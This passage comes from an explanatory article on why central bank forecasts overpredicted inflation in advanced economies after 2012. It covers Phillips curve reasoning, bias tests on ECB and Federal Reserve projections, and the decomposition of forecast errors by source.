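# The missing inflation puzzle: why forecasts overpredicted inflation after 2012

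## What the missing inflation puzzle is

The missing inflation puzzle is that inflation in many advanced economies did not rise after 2012 as much as the economic recovery led forecasters to expect. Central banks in the euro area, the United States and elsewhere repeatedly forecast a return to about 2% a year, but inflation kept coming in lower. In the euro area, inflation averaged 2.1% from 1999 to 2012 and 1.0% from 2013 to 2019, according to *Understanding low inflation in the euro area from 2013 to 2019* (Koester, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a study by European Central Bank (ECB) staff for the bank's strategy review.

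### Headline and underlying inflation

Those two averages are for headline inflation, the yearly rise in the whole consumer price index, including energy and food. The euro area's official index is the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP). Underlying inflation, which American writers usually call core inflation, leaves out energy and food. It averaged 1.6% in the earlier period and 1.0% in the later one.

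Central banks promise to control the headline rate because it includes food and energy, which households have to buy. They also study the underlying rate because those prices fluctuate for reasons central banks can't influence, such as weather, disease or politics. Yellen (2015) said in *Inflation Dynamics and Monetary Policy*, a lecture she gave as chair of the US Federal Reserve, that the underlying rate is usually the better guide to headline inflation in the medium term.

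The size of the puzzle depends on whether it is measured by headline or underlying inflation. Energy added half a point a year to euro area headline inflation up to 2012 and roughly nothing afterwards, which accounts for nearly half of the fall from 2.1% to 1.0%. The drop in underlying inflation, most of which came from services, is harder to explain than the effect of cheap oil. Oil also affects the underlying rate, since fuel is a cost in making and moving other goods. Koester and colleagues estimate that this indirect effect lowered inflation excluding energy by 0.3 points between 2013 and mid-2016.

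### Targets and forecasts

The ECB aimed at the time for inflation "below, but close to 2%", as the National Bank of Belgium's *Low inflation in the euro area* puts it. The Federal Reserve announced a 2% objective in January 2012. *Global Inflation Dynamics in the Post-Crisis Period* (Friedrich, 2014) compares 25 advanced economies, of which 21 had an explicit or implicit target of 2%. The other four were Australia, Iceland and Norway, which aimed at 2.5%, and South Korea, which aimed at 3%.

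Yellen gave two main reasons for worrying about inflation that stays well below such a target. The first is that a central bank cannot usefully cut its interest rate below a level somewhere near zero, called the effective lower bound. Borrowers are affected by the real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation. With the policy rate at zero, inflation of 2% gives a real rate of −2%, while inflation of 1% gives only −1%, so the bank has less power to fight a recession. The second is that debts become harder to repay. For example, people who took out fixed-rate mortgages expecting their pay to rise by 4% a year find the payments harder to meet if prices and pay stagnate.

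Interest rate changes take time to affect inflation. A cut first changes how much households and firms borrow and spend, then how fully the economy uses its workers and machines, and only later the prices firms charge. A central bank that waited for inflation to reach its target before changing course would act too late, so it sets policy based on its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead. Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction therefore lead to policy mistakes. If the bank forecasts 1.8% inflation in two years, it sees little need for more stimulus. If inflation then turns out to be 1.0%, policy was too tight.

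For example, when Yellen gave her lecture in September 2015, US headline inflation over the previous twelve months was close to zero. She attributed most of the shortfall to falling energy and import prices. She expected inflation to return to 2% within two or three years, and expected to start raising interest rates by the end of the year. Two years later, the Federal Reserve (2017) still reported that both headline and core inflation had generally run below 2% since it announced that objective.

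### The Phillips curve, term by term

Behind most such forecasts stands the Phillips curve, an equation that explains inflation by economic slack, expected inflation, past inflation and import prices. Ball and Mazumder (2011), in *Inflation Dynamics and the Great Recession*, start from Milton Friedman's 1968 version, in which inflation depends on expected inflation and on the distance between unemployment and its natural rate, the rate that by itself pushes inflation neither up nor down. Bobeica and Sokol (2019), in *Drivers of underlying inflation in the euro area over time*, estimate a fuller form for the ECB. In words it reads:

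inflation = constant + *a* × past inflation + *b* × expected inflation + *c* × output gap + *d* × import prices + residual

The output gap is the usual measure of slack, or unused capacity. It is actual minus potential output, as a percentage of potential, so it is negative when there is slack. In a slump, firms have idle machines and plenty of applicants for each job, so their costs rise slowly and they hesitate to raise prices. The coefficient *c* is the slope of the curve, or how much inflation changes when the gap changes by one percentage point. Koester and colleagues report slopes for the euro area from about 0.05 to 0.24. With a slope of 0.24, the output gap has to change by about four points to move inflation by one point. With a slope of 0.05, it has to change by about twenty.

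Past inflation belongs in the equation because firms and unions reset prices and wages only at intervals, often taking last year's increase into account. This gives inflation momentum. Bobeica and Sokol also use past inflation to capture people who base their expectations on the past.

A firm that fixes its prices for a year has to guess what its suppliers and competitors will charge during that year, and if it expects 2% inflation, it will tend to build that into its own prices. Yellen's equation for US core inflation, which uses quarterly data from 1990 to 2014, puts a weight of 0.41 on long-run expected inflation and weights of 0.36 and 0.23 on core inflation in the two preceding quarters. The weights add up to one, so once slack has gone and relative import prices are steady, core inflation settles at the rate people expect in the long run. Economists call this slow-moving rate trend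 inflation.

Much then depends on whether expectations are anchored, meaning that they stay put when current inflation moves. In Yellen's example, a temporary period of rising import prices raises inflation only for a while if expectations are anchored, but permanently if people revise their expectations upwards. Likewise, a run of low inflation lowers unanchored expectations, and inflation then stays low.

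The equation includes import prices because consumers buy imported goods and firms use imported parts and materials. The dollar had risen by about 15% in the year before Yellen spoke, and she counted the resulting fall in import prices among the larger drags on US inflation in 2015. An equation without this term would wrongly attribute that drag to slack or expectations. The residual is the part of inflation that the four terms don't explain. A long run of negative residuals is a sign that something is missing from the equation or has changed.

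### Missing disinflation, 2009–11

The Phillips curve had already failed in the opposite direction after the financial crisis of 2008, when unemployment soared but inflation fell by less than the curve implied. John Williams, soon to be president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in September 2010 that on past experience he "would have expected inflation to fall by twice as much".

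Ball and Mazumder estimated a simple Phillips curve on US data from 1960 to 2007, using average inflation over the previous four quarters as expected inflation, and then fed in actual unemployment for 2008–10. The equation predicted that core inflation would fall from 2.3% at the end of 2007 to −4.3% at the end of 2010, but it fell only to 0.6%. The forecast falls so far because nothing in the equation anchors expected inflation. Each quarter of high unemployment lowers inflation, which lowers expected inflation, so the next quarter starts from a lower level. In this equation, an extra percentage point of unemployment for one year permanently lowers core inflation by almost 0.8 points.

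Ball and Mazumder made two changes that brought the forecast to 0.3%, compared with actual inflation of 0.5%. They replaced the usual core measure with the weighted median of price changes across industries, and they let the slope of the Phillips curve flatten when inflation is low and stable. Others put more weight on anchored expectations. According to Friedrich's summary, the International Monetary Fund argued in 2013 that credible inflation targets had held inflation up and that it would stay near target as long as central banks kept their independence.

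Economies outside the United States also had slack and surprisingly high inflation. Output in Friedrich's 25 economies shrank by 3.6% on average in 2009. Yet from the last quarter of 2009 to the last quarter of 2011, headline inflation was above target, or only slightly below it, in all of them except Switzerland, Japan and Ireland.

### Missing inflation, from 2012

Then inflation fell while economies were recovering. In most of the same countries, it averaged clearly below target from early 2012 to late 2013, when Friedrich's data end. The idea that anchored expectations had prevented a collapse made this fall harder to explain. If expectations of 2% had held inflation up through the slump, they should have pulled it back to 2% as the slump ended.

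Europe did not quite fit this description at first. Friedrich and Gosselin (2015), in *Inflation Dynamics in the Post-Crisis Period*, point out that European output gaps were still widening in 2012 because of the sovereign debt crisis, so some fall in inflation was to be expected. But forecasters knew about that weakness and still overpredicted inflation. Low inflation was harder to explain in later years. The European Commission estimates that the euro area's output gap closed only in 2017, and Bobeica and Sokol found that unemployment was back at its pre-crisis level by 2019 while underlying inflation was still below its long-run average.

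Writers date the missing inflation differently. Friedrich starts it in 2012, when headline inflation began to fall across the advanced economies. The ECB studies use 2013–19 for the euro area, and Bobeica and Sokol date the drop in both headline and underlying inflation to 2013. Missing disinflation is usually dated to 2009–11, although some writers start it with the recession.

The name also took time to settle. Friedrich wrote of a "twin puzzle" in August 2014. Constâncio (2015), then vice-president of the ECB, used the same phrase a year later in *Understanding Inflation Dynamics and Monetary Policy*, his remarks at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole. He called its second half "excessive disinflation", which describes the falling inflation of 2012–14 better than the flat inflation that followed. "Missing inflation" appears in the title of a 2016 working paper, which Bobeica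 and Jarociński later summarised for general readers in *Missing disinflation and missing inflation*.

Bobeica and Jarociński doubt that there is a puzzle. They used a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that explains each variable by the past values of all of them. Theirs had 23 domestic and global variables. When they gave it the actual figures for domestic output, unemployment and similar series, its forecast followed euro area inflation closely through the second episode. They think a Phillips curve with only one measure of activity and one of foreign influence has too few variables. This is a fair warning against drawing conclusions from any single equation. But they acknowledge that the exercise relies on later output data that no forecaster had, so it is no excuse for the published forecasts. They were also writing before 2017–19, when the recovery was complete and inflation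 was still low.

Their exercise also separates two reasons for forecast errors that people tend to lump together as a "puzzle". An inflation forecast can fail because the economy turned out weaker than the forecaster assumed, in which case the forecaster's account of inflation may still be sound. It can also fail when the output figures are right, in which case the account of inflation is at fault.

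### A worked model

A small example shows the second sort of failure in numbers that anyone can check by hand. The worked model is an invented Phillips curve. Its figures resemble those of the euro area, but nobody estimated them from data:

inflation = 0.5 × last year's inflation + 0.5 × expected inflation + 0.2 × output gap

Inflation here means underlying inflation. Expected inflation stays at 1.9%, a natural reading of "below, but close to" 2%. The slope of 0.2 is towards the steep end of the range that Koester and colleagues report, and the calculation omits import prices for simplicity. Inflation starts at 1.1% in 2013, and the output gap then rises by one point a year, from −3 in 2014 to +1 in 2018.

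The 2014 forecast is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.55 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.90. The 2015 forecast uses that 0.90 as last year's inflation, and each later forecast through 2018 uses the previous year's forecast in the same way. The forecast error is actual underlying inflation minus the forecast, so a negative error is an overprediction. Actual underlying inflation stayed near 1% throughout and is rounded to 1.0 for every year in the table.

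| Year | Output gap | Forecast | Actual (rounded) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −3 | 0.90 | 1.0 | +0.10 |
| 2015 | −2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2016 | −1 | 1.25 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.0 | −0.58 |
| 2018 | +1 | 1.94 | 1.0 | −0.94 |

The model does well in the first two years, when slack is large, and then becomes steadily less accurate. Estimated equations have the same pattern. Bobeica and Sokol ran 550 versions of the Phillips curve and could explain much of the weakness in underlying inflation from 2013 to mid-2017, but not after that. Koester and colleagues, using data to the end of 2019, found mostly negative and fairly large residuals from late 2017 on.

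The model forecasts inflation of 1.94 percent for 2018, almost entirely because it assumes that people expect 1.9 percent. The low starting point of 2013 lowers the forecast by less than 0.03 points, and the five output gaps together raise it by about 0.06. Some of the error has accumulated from earlier years, because the model builds each forecast on the last. If it were given the actual 2017 rate of 1.0 percent, it would forecast 1.65 percent for 2018, and the error would shrink from 0.94 to 0.65 points.

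Economists have proposed that slack was larger than official estimates showed, that inflation had become less responsive to it, that inflation expectations had fallen, that foreign competition or firms' pricing held prices down, and that the price index mismeasured inflation. To solve the puzzle, one or more of these explanations must lower the 2018 forecast by most of a percentage point without making the 2014 and 2015 forecasts inaccurate.

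## Checking whether the errors are systematic

Inflation could fall below forecast for a few years by chance. Before looking for a cause, an economist has to show that the errors are biased, meaning that their average differs from zero by more than chance would produce.

### Testing for bias

The standard test is a regression with nothing in it but a constant. For all the forecasts that an institution made the same number of quarters ahead, it reads:

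forecast error = *μ* + *u*

Here *u* is the random part of each error, and the estimate of *μ* is the average error. Economists divide that average by its standard error, which measures how far it would stray from zero by chance. By convention, a ratio above about 2 or below about −2 counts as evidence of bias.

The textbook formula for the standard error treats each forecast error as separate evidence, but long forecasts made every quarter cover overlapping periods. A forecast made in March 2014 for March 2016 shares seven quarters with one made in June 2014 for June 2016. The fall in oil prices that began in 2014 caused errors in both, and in the forecasts made just before and after them, so eight negative errors in a row may reflect a single surprise. Even the best possible two-year forecasts would have errors that are correlated up to seven quarters apart.

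The usual remedy, named after the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, adds the resemblance between neighbouring errors to the formula:

squared standard error = (1/*T*) × [*γ*₀ + 2 × (*w*₁*γ*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂ + … )]

*T* is the number of forecasts, *γ*₀ is the variance of the errors, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are the covariances between errors one and two quarters apart, and so on. The weights *w* shrink as the gap between errors grows, and the sum often stops one quarter short of the forecast horizon. If neighbouring errors are similar, the covariances are positive and the standard error rises.

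Suppose the worked model makes a fresh forecast each year from the previous year's actual inflation. The errors for 2014 to 2018 are then +0.10, −0.05, −0.25, −0.45 and −0.65, with an average of −0.26. Although these forecasts don't overlap, the same correction applies because the errors drift downwards and each resembles the one before. Without the correction, the standard error is 0.12 and the ratio is −2.2, which suggests bias. Allowing for the resemblance between adjacent years, with a weight of one half, raises the standard error to 0.14 and reduces the ratio to −1.8, too small to suggest bias.

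So a model that ends up 0.65 points too high can pass the test if the sample is short enough. The real sample is hardly longer, because the seven years from 2013 to 2019 contain only three non-overlapping two-year forecasts. Failing to find bias in so few forecasts is weak evidence that there was none.

### The forecast record

The ECB publishes projections every quarter for the current calendar year and at least the next two. ECB staff prepare them, joined in June and December by staff from the national central banks. Lambrias and Page (2019), in *The performance of the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections since the financial crisis*, compared these projections with the outcomes. Staff first projected headline inflation of around 1.5% for each year from 2014 to 2016, then cut the figure repeatedly, largely because oil prices were falling. Actual inflation in those years was between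 about 0.2% and 0.5%. The headline projections for 2017 and 2018 were close to the outcomes.

Staff consistently overpredicted underlying inflation. Lambrias and Page found that inflation excluding energy and food had come in below projection persistently since 2013, though the errors were much smaller than those for the volatile components. Koester and colleagues report persistent overprediction of inflation excluding energy alone, using the projections that staff made each March for the following calendar year. Their figures imply an average overprediction of a little over 0.4 points from 2013 to 2019, which is large for a series that averaged about 1%.

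After the sovereign debt crisis, staff tended to underpredict growth, most of all for 2017, but underlying inflation was still lower than they forecast. Weak growth therefore can't explain why they overpredicted inflation, and the fault lay in their understanding of inflation, at least in the later years.

Other forecasters of euro area inflation did no better than the ECB. Lambrias and Page compared the ECB's forecasts with those of the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the ECB's quarterly poll of private economists. They used forecasts made each spring for the following year, and averaged the ECB's March and June projections because the June ones come out last and benefit from newer data. From 2010 to 2018 the ECB's root mean square error, a measure of typical error,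 equalled that of the private forecasters and was smaller than those of the other institutions. All five overpredicted headline inflation from 2013 to 2016, and they all overpredicted underlying inflation too.

Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, compared the ECB's forecasts with a different set of rival forecasts and found a similar result. Up to 2019, the forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from private economists had errors within 3% of the ECB's at every horizon. Forecasts derived from inflation swaps, contracts whose payments depend on future inflation, had errors within about 6% of the ECB's at horizons of two quarters or more. The differences were not statistically significant.

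Each member of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee submits forecasts of inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the measure used for the 2% objective. The Fed publishes these forecasts in the Summary of Economic Projections. In September 2012 their central range was 1.6% to 2.0% for 2013 and 2014 and 1.8% to 2.0% for 2015. By December the members had lowered the bottom of the range to 1.3%, 1.5% and 1.7% for the three years, but left the top at 2.0%. PCE inflation then stayed mostly below 2% until 2020, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024). The paper regresses the forecast errors for 2012–20 on a constant and on forecast revisions, and finds a statistically significant bias towards overprediction.

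Errors in forecasting core inflation look smaller in the United States than in the euro area. The Chicago Fed calculates that from 2011 to 2019 policymakers' projections of core PCE inflation for the next year missed by about a quarter of a percentage point on average and were usually within half a point. Policymakers repeatedly projected that inflation would reach 2% within a couple of years, but it did not settle there. The comparison with the euro area figure of 0.4 is rough because the price indices, horizons and averaging methods differ.

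In April 2013 the Bank of Japan promised to reach 2% inflation in about two years. It postponed the target date six times and removed it from its outlook report in April 2018, with inflation still below 2%. The date was partly a goal, so it is hard to use in a regression, but the six postponements in a row show errors in the same direction.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| ECB and Eurosystem staff, first projections | Headline HICP inflation of about 1.5% in each of 2014, 2015 and 2016 | About 0.2% to 0.5% |
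| Federal Reserve policymakers, September 2012 | Headline PCE inflation of 1.8% to 2.0% in 2015 | Close to zero over the twelve months before September 2015 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers, 2011–19 | Core PCE inflation back at 2% within a couple of years | No lasting return to 2% |
| Bank of Japan, April 2013 | 2% in about two years | Still below 2% in April 2018 |

*The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2021) cites a 2016 working paper on forecasts by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, as part of its evidence that many monetary authorities consistently overestimated inflation after the financial crisis.

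### How an average hides bias

Despite this record, the standard test often finds no bias in the ECB's forecasts. The ECB's average error for headline inflation from 2010 to 2018 was only −0.04 points, the closest to zero of the five forecasters that Lambrias and Page compared. The Commission and the private forecasters had the largest average errors, at −0.12. But all five underpredicted inflation in 2010–12, overpredicted it in 2013–16 and underpredicted it again in 2017–18, so their errors offset one another in the average.

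*An Analysis of the Eurosystem/ECB Projections* (Kontogeorgos and Lambrias, 2019) concluded that the inflation projections were rational, meaning unbiased and making full use of the available information. The revised version, *Evaluating the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections* (2022), reached the same conclusion for the full sample but added that this result hid two periods of significant bias. Staff persistently underpredicted inflation before the financial crisis and overpredicted it after 2013.

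Splitting the sample at 2013 raises a problem, because anyone who picks out a run of negative errors and then tests that run will find bias too easily. Chahad and colleagues guard against this with a method by the econometricians Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan. They run the test on a window of fixed length, move the window forward a quarter at a time, and compare the largest test statistic with a stricter critical value that allows for the number of windows tried.

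Whether forecasts of headline inflation appear biased depends on the length of the window. Tests over 32-quarter windows showed bias at almost every horizon, and the windows ending around 2007–09 and 2020 stood out. The bias disappeared in 40-quarter windows, which took in errors of the opposite sign.

The result for inflation excluding energy and food is firmer because it held regardless of window length. At a four-quarter horizon, the forecast error changed sign only three times in roughly 50 quarters, and at longer horizons only twice. Independent errors would change sign about every other quarter. Overlapping forecasts produce longer runs, but at a four-quarter horizon overlap explains runs of only about a year. Staff overpredicted this measure from 2013 until the first half of 2021, but the ordinary test on the full sample detects no bias because large underpredictions followed.

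Errors can also cancel within a single year. Headline inflation is a weighted average of its components, and Koester and colleagues found that from 2017 to 2019, higher-than-expected energy inflation offset the overprediction of the other components. Suppose energy makes up a tenth of the index and its prices rise four points faster than forecast, which adds 0.4 points to headline inflation. If all other prices rise 0.4 points more slowly than forecast, they subtract 0.36 points, so headline inflation is only 0.04 points above forecast. Someone who checked only the headline forecasts would have concluded that the problem was over by 2017, just when the part of inflation that monetary policy can influence was furthest from what the recovery seemed to imply.

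### Sorting the errors by the level of inflation

If errors cancel because forecasters err in one direction when inflation is low and in the other when it is high, a test can look for exactly that. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, estimated this equation on the ECB's confidential quarterly projections from 1999 to 2023:

forecast error = *μ* + *θ* × *G* + *u*, where *G* = 1 if *S* ≥ *γ*, and 0 otherwise

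*S* is the inflation rate that staff could see when they made the forecast. The researchers approximated it by averaging inflation in the previous quarter and in the first month of the current one. *γ* is a threshold estimated along with the other coefficients. The average error is *μ* when *S* is below *γ* and *μ* + *θ* otherwise.

The estimated threshold was 1.8% at nearly every horizon. Earlier studies had inferred the same figure for the ECB's real aim from its interest rate decisions, so "below, but close to, 2%" seems to have meant 1.8% in practice. When inflation was above the threshold, staff underpredicted it by 0.10 points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. When inflation was below the threshold, they overpredicted it by 0.09 points four quarters ahead, but with a standard error of 0.17, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

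So the bias that Granziera and colleagues established is in the opposite direction to the one that needs explaining here. Their earlier versions claimed more. The 2021 abstract reported overprediction when inflation was below target, and so did a 2022 draft by Granziera and colleagues. The abstract of the article as Granziera and colleagues (2025) published it mentions only underprediction above 1.8%. The estimates for forecasts made four quarters ahead show how the results moved:

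| Version | Sample | Threshold | Average error when inflation was low | Average error when inflation was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 working paper | 1999–2019 | 1.8%, fixed in advance | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| 2022 draft | From 1999; the text gives both 2019 and 2021 as the end | 1.94%, estimated | −0.48 | +0.76 |
| 2024 working paper | 1999–2023, without the largest errors | 1.80%, estimated | −0.09 | +0.37 |

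The 2021 and 2024 estimates are almost the same, despite a longer sample and a different method. The main change was in the claim. In 2021 the statistically significant coefficient was the 0.44-point difference between the two groups of errors. This shows that staff erred differently when inflation was low, but not that their errors at those times differed from zero, and an average of −0.07 gives little reason to think they did.

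The much larger numbers in the 2022 draft probably come from sorting the errors differently. A variant in the 2024 paper sorts them by the inflation rate that eventually occurred instead of the rate at the time of forecasting. The variant's thresholds for one to four quarters ahead are 1.87%, 1.84%, 1.89% and 1.94%, all within a hundredth of a point of those in the 2022 draft, and its coefficients are nearly as large. Sorting by the eventual rate makes unbiased forecasts look biased, because inflation tends to end up low in quarters when a surprise has pulled it down, and in those quarters even an ideal forecast will have been too high. A fair test has to sort the errors by information the forecaster had when making the forecast.

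The 2024 result is also fragile. Granziera and colleagues got the same answer with the threshold at 1.7% or 1.75% as at 1.8%, but at 1.85% or 1.9% the effect was no longer significant. Moving the threshold by 0.05 points shouldn't matter if forecasters really behave differently on either side of it.

None of this contradicts the overprediction of 2013–19, because the forecasts made at low inflation come from several episodes. They include those of 2009 and early 2010, when inflation was also below 1.8% and staff went on to underpredict it, and some made just before the surge of 2021. The test keeps errors at high inflation from cancelling those at low inflation, but errors can still cancel among the low-inflation years. The test also uses headline inflation, for which the evidence of bias was already weaker.

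For comparison, Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found bias in the bank's forecasts after splitting them by whether inflation was below its target when each forecast was made.

### Did the ECB forecast its target on purpose?

The ECB's projections reach about 1.8% within roughly a year, wherever inflation starts. Granziera and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate. Households and firms pay attention to a central bank's forecasts, so the ECB could use a forecast of a quick return to target to steer their expectations. They call this a conjecture.

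Theory and experiments offer some support for the idea. In a model by Gomez-Barrero and Parra-Polania, a central bank gains most from shading its forecasts at intermediate horizons, where it knows more than the public and can still affect the outcome. The ECB's bias is likewise largest about a year ahead. In a laboratory experiment by Duffy and Heinemann, volunteers playing central bankers announced forecasts that differed from their true ones in order to move expectations. At the Federal Reserve, Romer and Romer found that the staff's forecasts, which stay secret for five years, were better than the ones policymakers publish. The ECB has only one set of forecasts for both internal use and publication.

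Granziera and colleagues also tried to rule out more innocent explanations for the bias. It remained after they accounted for errors in the assumed paths of oil prices, interest rates and the exchange rate. They also built forecasts from simple statistical models, using only data available at the time, but most of these erred in the opposite direction because they stayed near the current inflation rate for too long. A forecast of 1.8% in every quarter did produce a similar bias.

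The forecasts of private economists and inflation-swap traders erred in the same direction as the ECB's and by similar amounts, which is the main evidence against deliberate shading. Private economists have no reason to steer expectations for the ECB, and traders lose money if they are wrong. Lambrias and Page conclude that the cause was probably common to all forecasters, such as an unforeseeable shock or a change in how the economy works.

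The hypothesis could still hold if outside forecasters copied the central bank, and Granziera and colleagues cite research showing that published projections affect private expectations. But if the ECB had shaded its forecasts and others had partly followed, the ECB's errors should have been the most biased. From 2010 to 2018 they were the least biased, although that comparison is less decisive than it looks because errors cancelled out. The timing doesn't fit well either. The ECB's aim was for headline inflation, and in 2017–19 its staff forecast headline inflation well while still overpredicting the underlying rate. It is hard to see what they would have gained by shading a component.

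Caution could produce a similar pattern even if staff had no wish to influence the public. If they cut a forecast by half as much as the news warrants, the next error will be negative again. Chahad and colleagues found signs of such slow revision in projections of headline inflation up to three quarters ahead, and in projections of inflation excluding energy and food at most horizons. They warn that a series of shocks in the same direction would look much the same in the data.

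The case against the forecasting models also has a gap. Granziera and colleagues tested mostly simple time-series models, which extrapolate from past data and have no term for long-run inflation expectations. Phillips curves with anchored expectations behave quite differently. The worked model's forecasts also return to target, with no motive involved, because it assumes anchored expectations. Staff and private economists who believed expectations were well anchored would have forecast a return to target in good faith.

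## Splitting the errors by source

Each ECB projection starts from conditioning assumptions, paths that staff take as given. According to Lambrias and Page, staff take oil prices from futures markets and interest rates and share prices from market expectations, and they hold exchange rates constant over the whole horizon. Staff also forecast foreign demand for euro area exports separately. If one of these paths turns out wrong, the inflation forecast will be wrong too, even if the model is sound. Errors from the assumptions therefore have to be removed before the model can be repaired.

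### Errors from the assumptions

The calculation is simple:

error from assumptions = sum of (actual value − assumed value) × elasticity

leftover = total forecast error − error from assumptions

The elasticity is how much the model's inflation forecast changes when an assumption changes by one unit. For example, Diev, Kalantzis and colleagues (2021), in *What explains the persistent weakness of euro area inflation since 2013?*, use an estimate that a €10 rise in the price of a barrel of oil adds 0.1 points to consumer prices through firms' production costs. They assume the effect arrives evenly over two years.

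Suppose futures prices implied that oil would cost €80, but it fell to €50. The assumption error is −€30, which lowers prices by 0.3 points, or 0.15 points in each of the two years. If the total forecast error for inflation excluding energy was −0.45 in one of those years, oil accounts for −0.15, leaving −0.30. The forecaster then does the same for the exchange rate, interest rates and the other assumptions.

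Koester and colleagues applied this method to the ECB's March projections. They took the elasticities from the models that the euro area's national central banks use to build them. Errors in the assumptions accounted for about half of the overprediction of inflation excluding energy from 2013 to 2019. The remaining error averaged about −0.2 percentage points a year and grew markedly towards the end of the period.

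Oil was the most important assumption for headline inflation. Koester and colleagues estimate that it lowered headline inflation by about 0.7 percentage points between 2013 and mid-2016. The indirect effect described earlier accounts for 0.3 points of this, and the fuel and other energy that households buy account for about 0.4. Only the part of oil's effect that futures markets failed to foresee counts as a forecast error, but that part was large enough to dominate the headline errors of 2015 and 2016, according to Lambrias and Page. The euro's fall in 2014–15 offset some of this error by making imports more expensive. Its rise in 2017 and early 2018 probably contributed to the overprediction of underlying inflation.

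A better model of inflation would not have prevented these errors. Eurosystem staff looked for a better way to forecast oil prices but found nothing that consistently beat futures prices, although a combination of several models did well in some periods. Their forecasts of world trade were easier to correct. Staff persistently overpredicted trade from 2012 to 2016, partly because trade had stopped growing faster than world output. From 2016 they assumed the two would grow at similar rates in the medium term, and their forecasts improved.

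Lambrias and Page also found a leftover error for headline inflation that was negative every year from 2013. It was small in 2017 and 2018, while the leftover error for inflation excluding energy was growing. Headline inflation includes energy price changes that the oil assumption doesn't capture, such as those caused by taxes, and these may have hidden the growing error.

### Staff judgement

The leftover error reflects the models' faults, but also the effects of government policies that staff did not foresee and of staff's own judgement. Staff adjust the models' results when they think the models are missing something, so a published projection may depend on oil prices more or less than the standard elasticity implies.

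Suppose staff assumed that oil prices would rise, and judged that firms would pass on twice as much of the cost as the model implied. If oil prices then stayed flat, the inflation forecast would be too high by twice the amount implied by the model's elasticity. The calculation would attribute half of the error to oil and leave the other half unexplained, although all of it came from the oil price assumption. Staff could equally have assumed a smaller effect than the model implied, in which case the calculation would attribute too much of the error to oil. Koester and colleagues therefore treat the split as a rough order of magnitude that is more reliable over many years than in any single year.

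The two ECB studies disagree about whether forecasters' judgement caused the overprediction. Koester and colleagues name it as a source of the errors in the longer forecasts. Lambrias and Page think judgement is an unlikely cause, because all the forecasters they compared erred in the same direction. That argument works only if forecasters made their judgements independently, but a shared belief in anchored expectations could have led them all to the same mistake.

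### What staff got wrong about jobs and pay

Staff also forecast employment and wages, and their errors in those forecasts help explain why they overpredicted inflation. Koester and colleagues found that staff overpredicted wage growth in most years from 2013 but persistently underpredicted employment growth, by a wide margin, from 2014. If their only mistake had been to expect too much demand, they would have overpredicted employment as well as wages and prices.

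An unexpected increase in firms' demand for workers raises both employment and pay. An unexpected increase in the supply of workers raises employment but holds pay down, and staff failed to foresee this combination. A rise in part-time work could produce the same pattern, since it raises the number of people in jobs while lowering average pay per person. But it explains only part of the errors, because staff also underpredicted total hours worked and overpredicted hourly pay.

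Most of the unexpected jobs must have gone to people whom staff had expected to be unemployed, rather than to new entrants to the labour force. Staff underpredicted the growth of the labour force only from 2016, and by much less than they underpredicted employment. Koester and colleagues suggest that labour market reforms after the financial crisis caused this extra supply of labour. If so, unemployment could fall further than before without pushing up wages, and a forecaster who kept the old estimate of the natural rate of unemployment would have expected too much inflation.

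### Breaking the errors into shocks

The ECB also has a structural model, the New Area-Wide Model, built from the assumed behaviour of households, firms and the central bank. In the model, unexpected changes, or shocks, cause the economy's ups and downs. A demand shock might be a change in government spending, and a supply shock a change in technology. Economists can work out which shocks would make the model reproduce a forecast made two years earlier, and which would make it reproduce what happened. The difference between a shock's contributions in the two cases is the part of the forecast error due to that shock.

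Koester and colleagues split the forecast errors for inflation excluding energy by source. Demand was mostly stronger than staff expected, which should have raised inflation above the forecasts. This fits the fact that staff underpredicted growth, especially in household spending, in 2014–17. In 2013–16 supply shocks lowered inflation relative to the forecasts by more than stronger demand raised it. In 2017–19 foreign shocks, which include oil prices, foreign demand and competitors' export prices, made the largest negative contribution to the errors.

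Within the supply group, the negative contributions of 2013–17 came from markup shocks, which change the margin firms add to their costs or workers obtain in their wages. Koester and colleagues interpret these shocks as a loss of pricing power after the sovereign debt crisis. The term "markup shock" explains less than it seems to, because it covers price and wage changes that the rest of the model can't explain.

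Technology shocks increasingly raised inflation in 2017–19. Koester and colleagues link this to digitalisation and online shopping, which is odd, since both would normally lower costs. Their other explanation, that productivity grew less than staff had forecast, is more convincing because weaker productivity growth makes each unit of output more expensive to produce.

The ECB re-estimated the model three times during the period, so the forecasts and the outcomes were not always run through the same version. Koester and colleagues used the December 2019 projections for the outcomes and ran them through the newest version, which has additional shocks for long-term interest rates and bank lending rates. Some of the difference between a forecast and an outcome may therefore reflect changes in the model. The large foreign contribution in 2017–19 is also hard to reconcile with the simpler method,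 which found that errors in the assumptions, most of them foreign, explained less of the overprediction towards the end.

### Yellen's simulations for the United States

The methods so far split forecast errors, whereas Yellen split the gap between inflation and the 2% objective. These differ because slack that forecasters know about can keep inflation below 2% without causing forecast errors. Her method is still useful here because it shows how much of low inflation a standard Phillips curve can explain, and when the curve stops explaining it.

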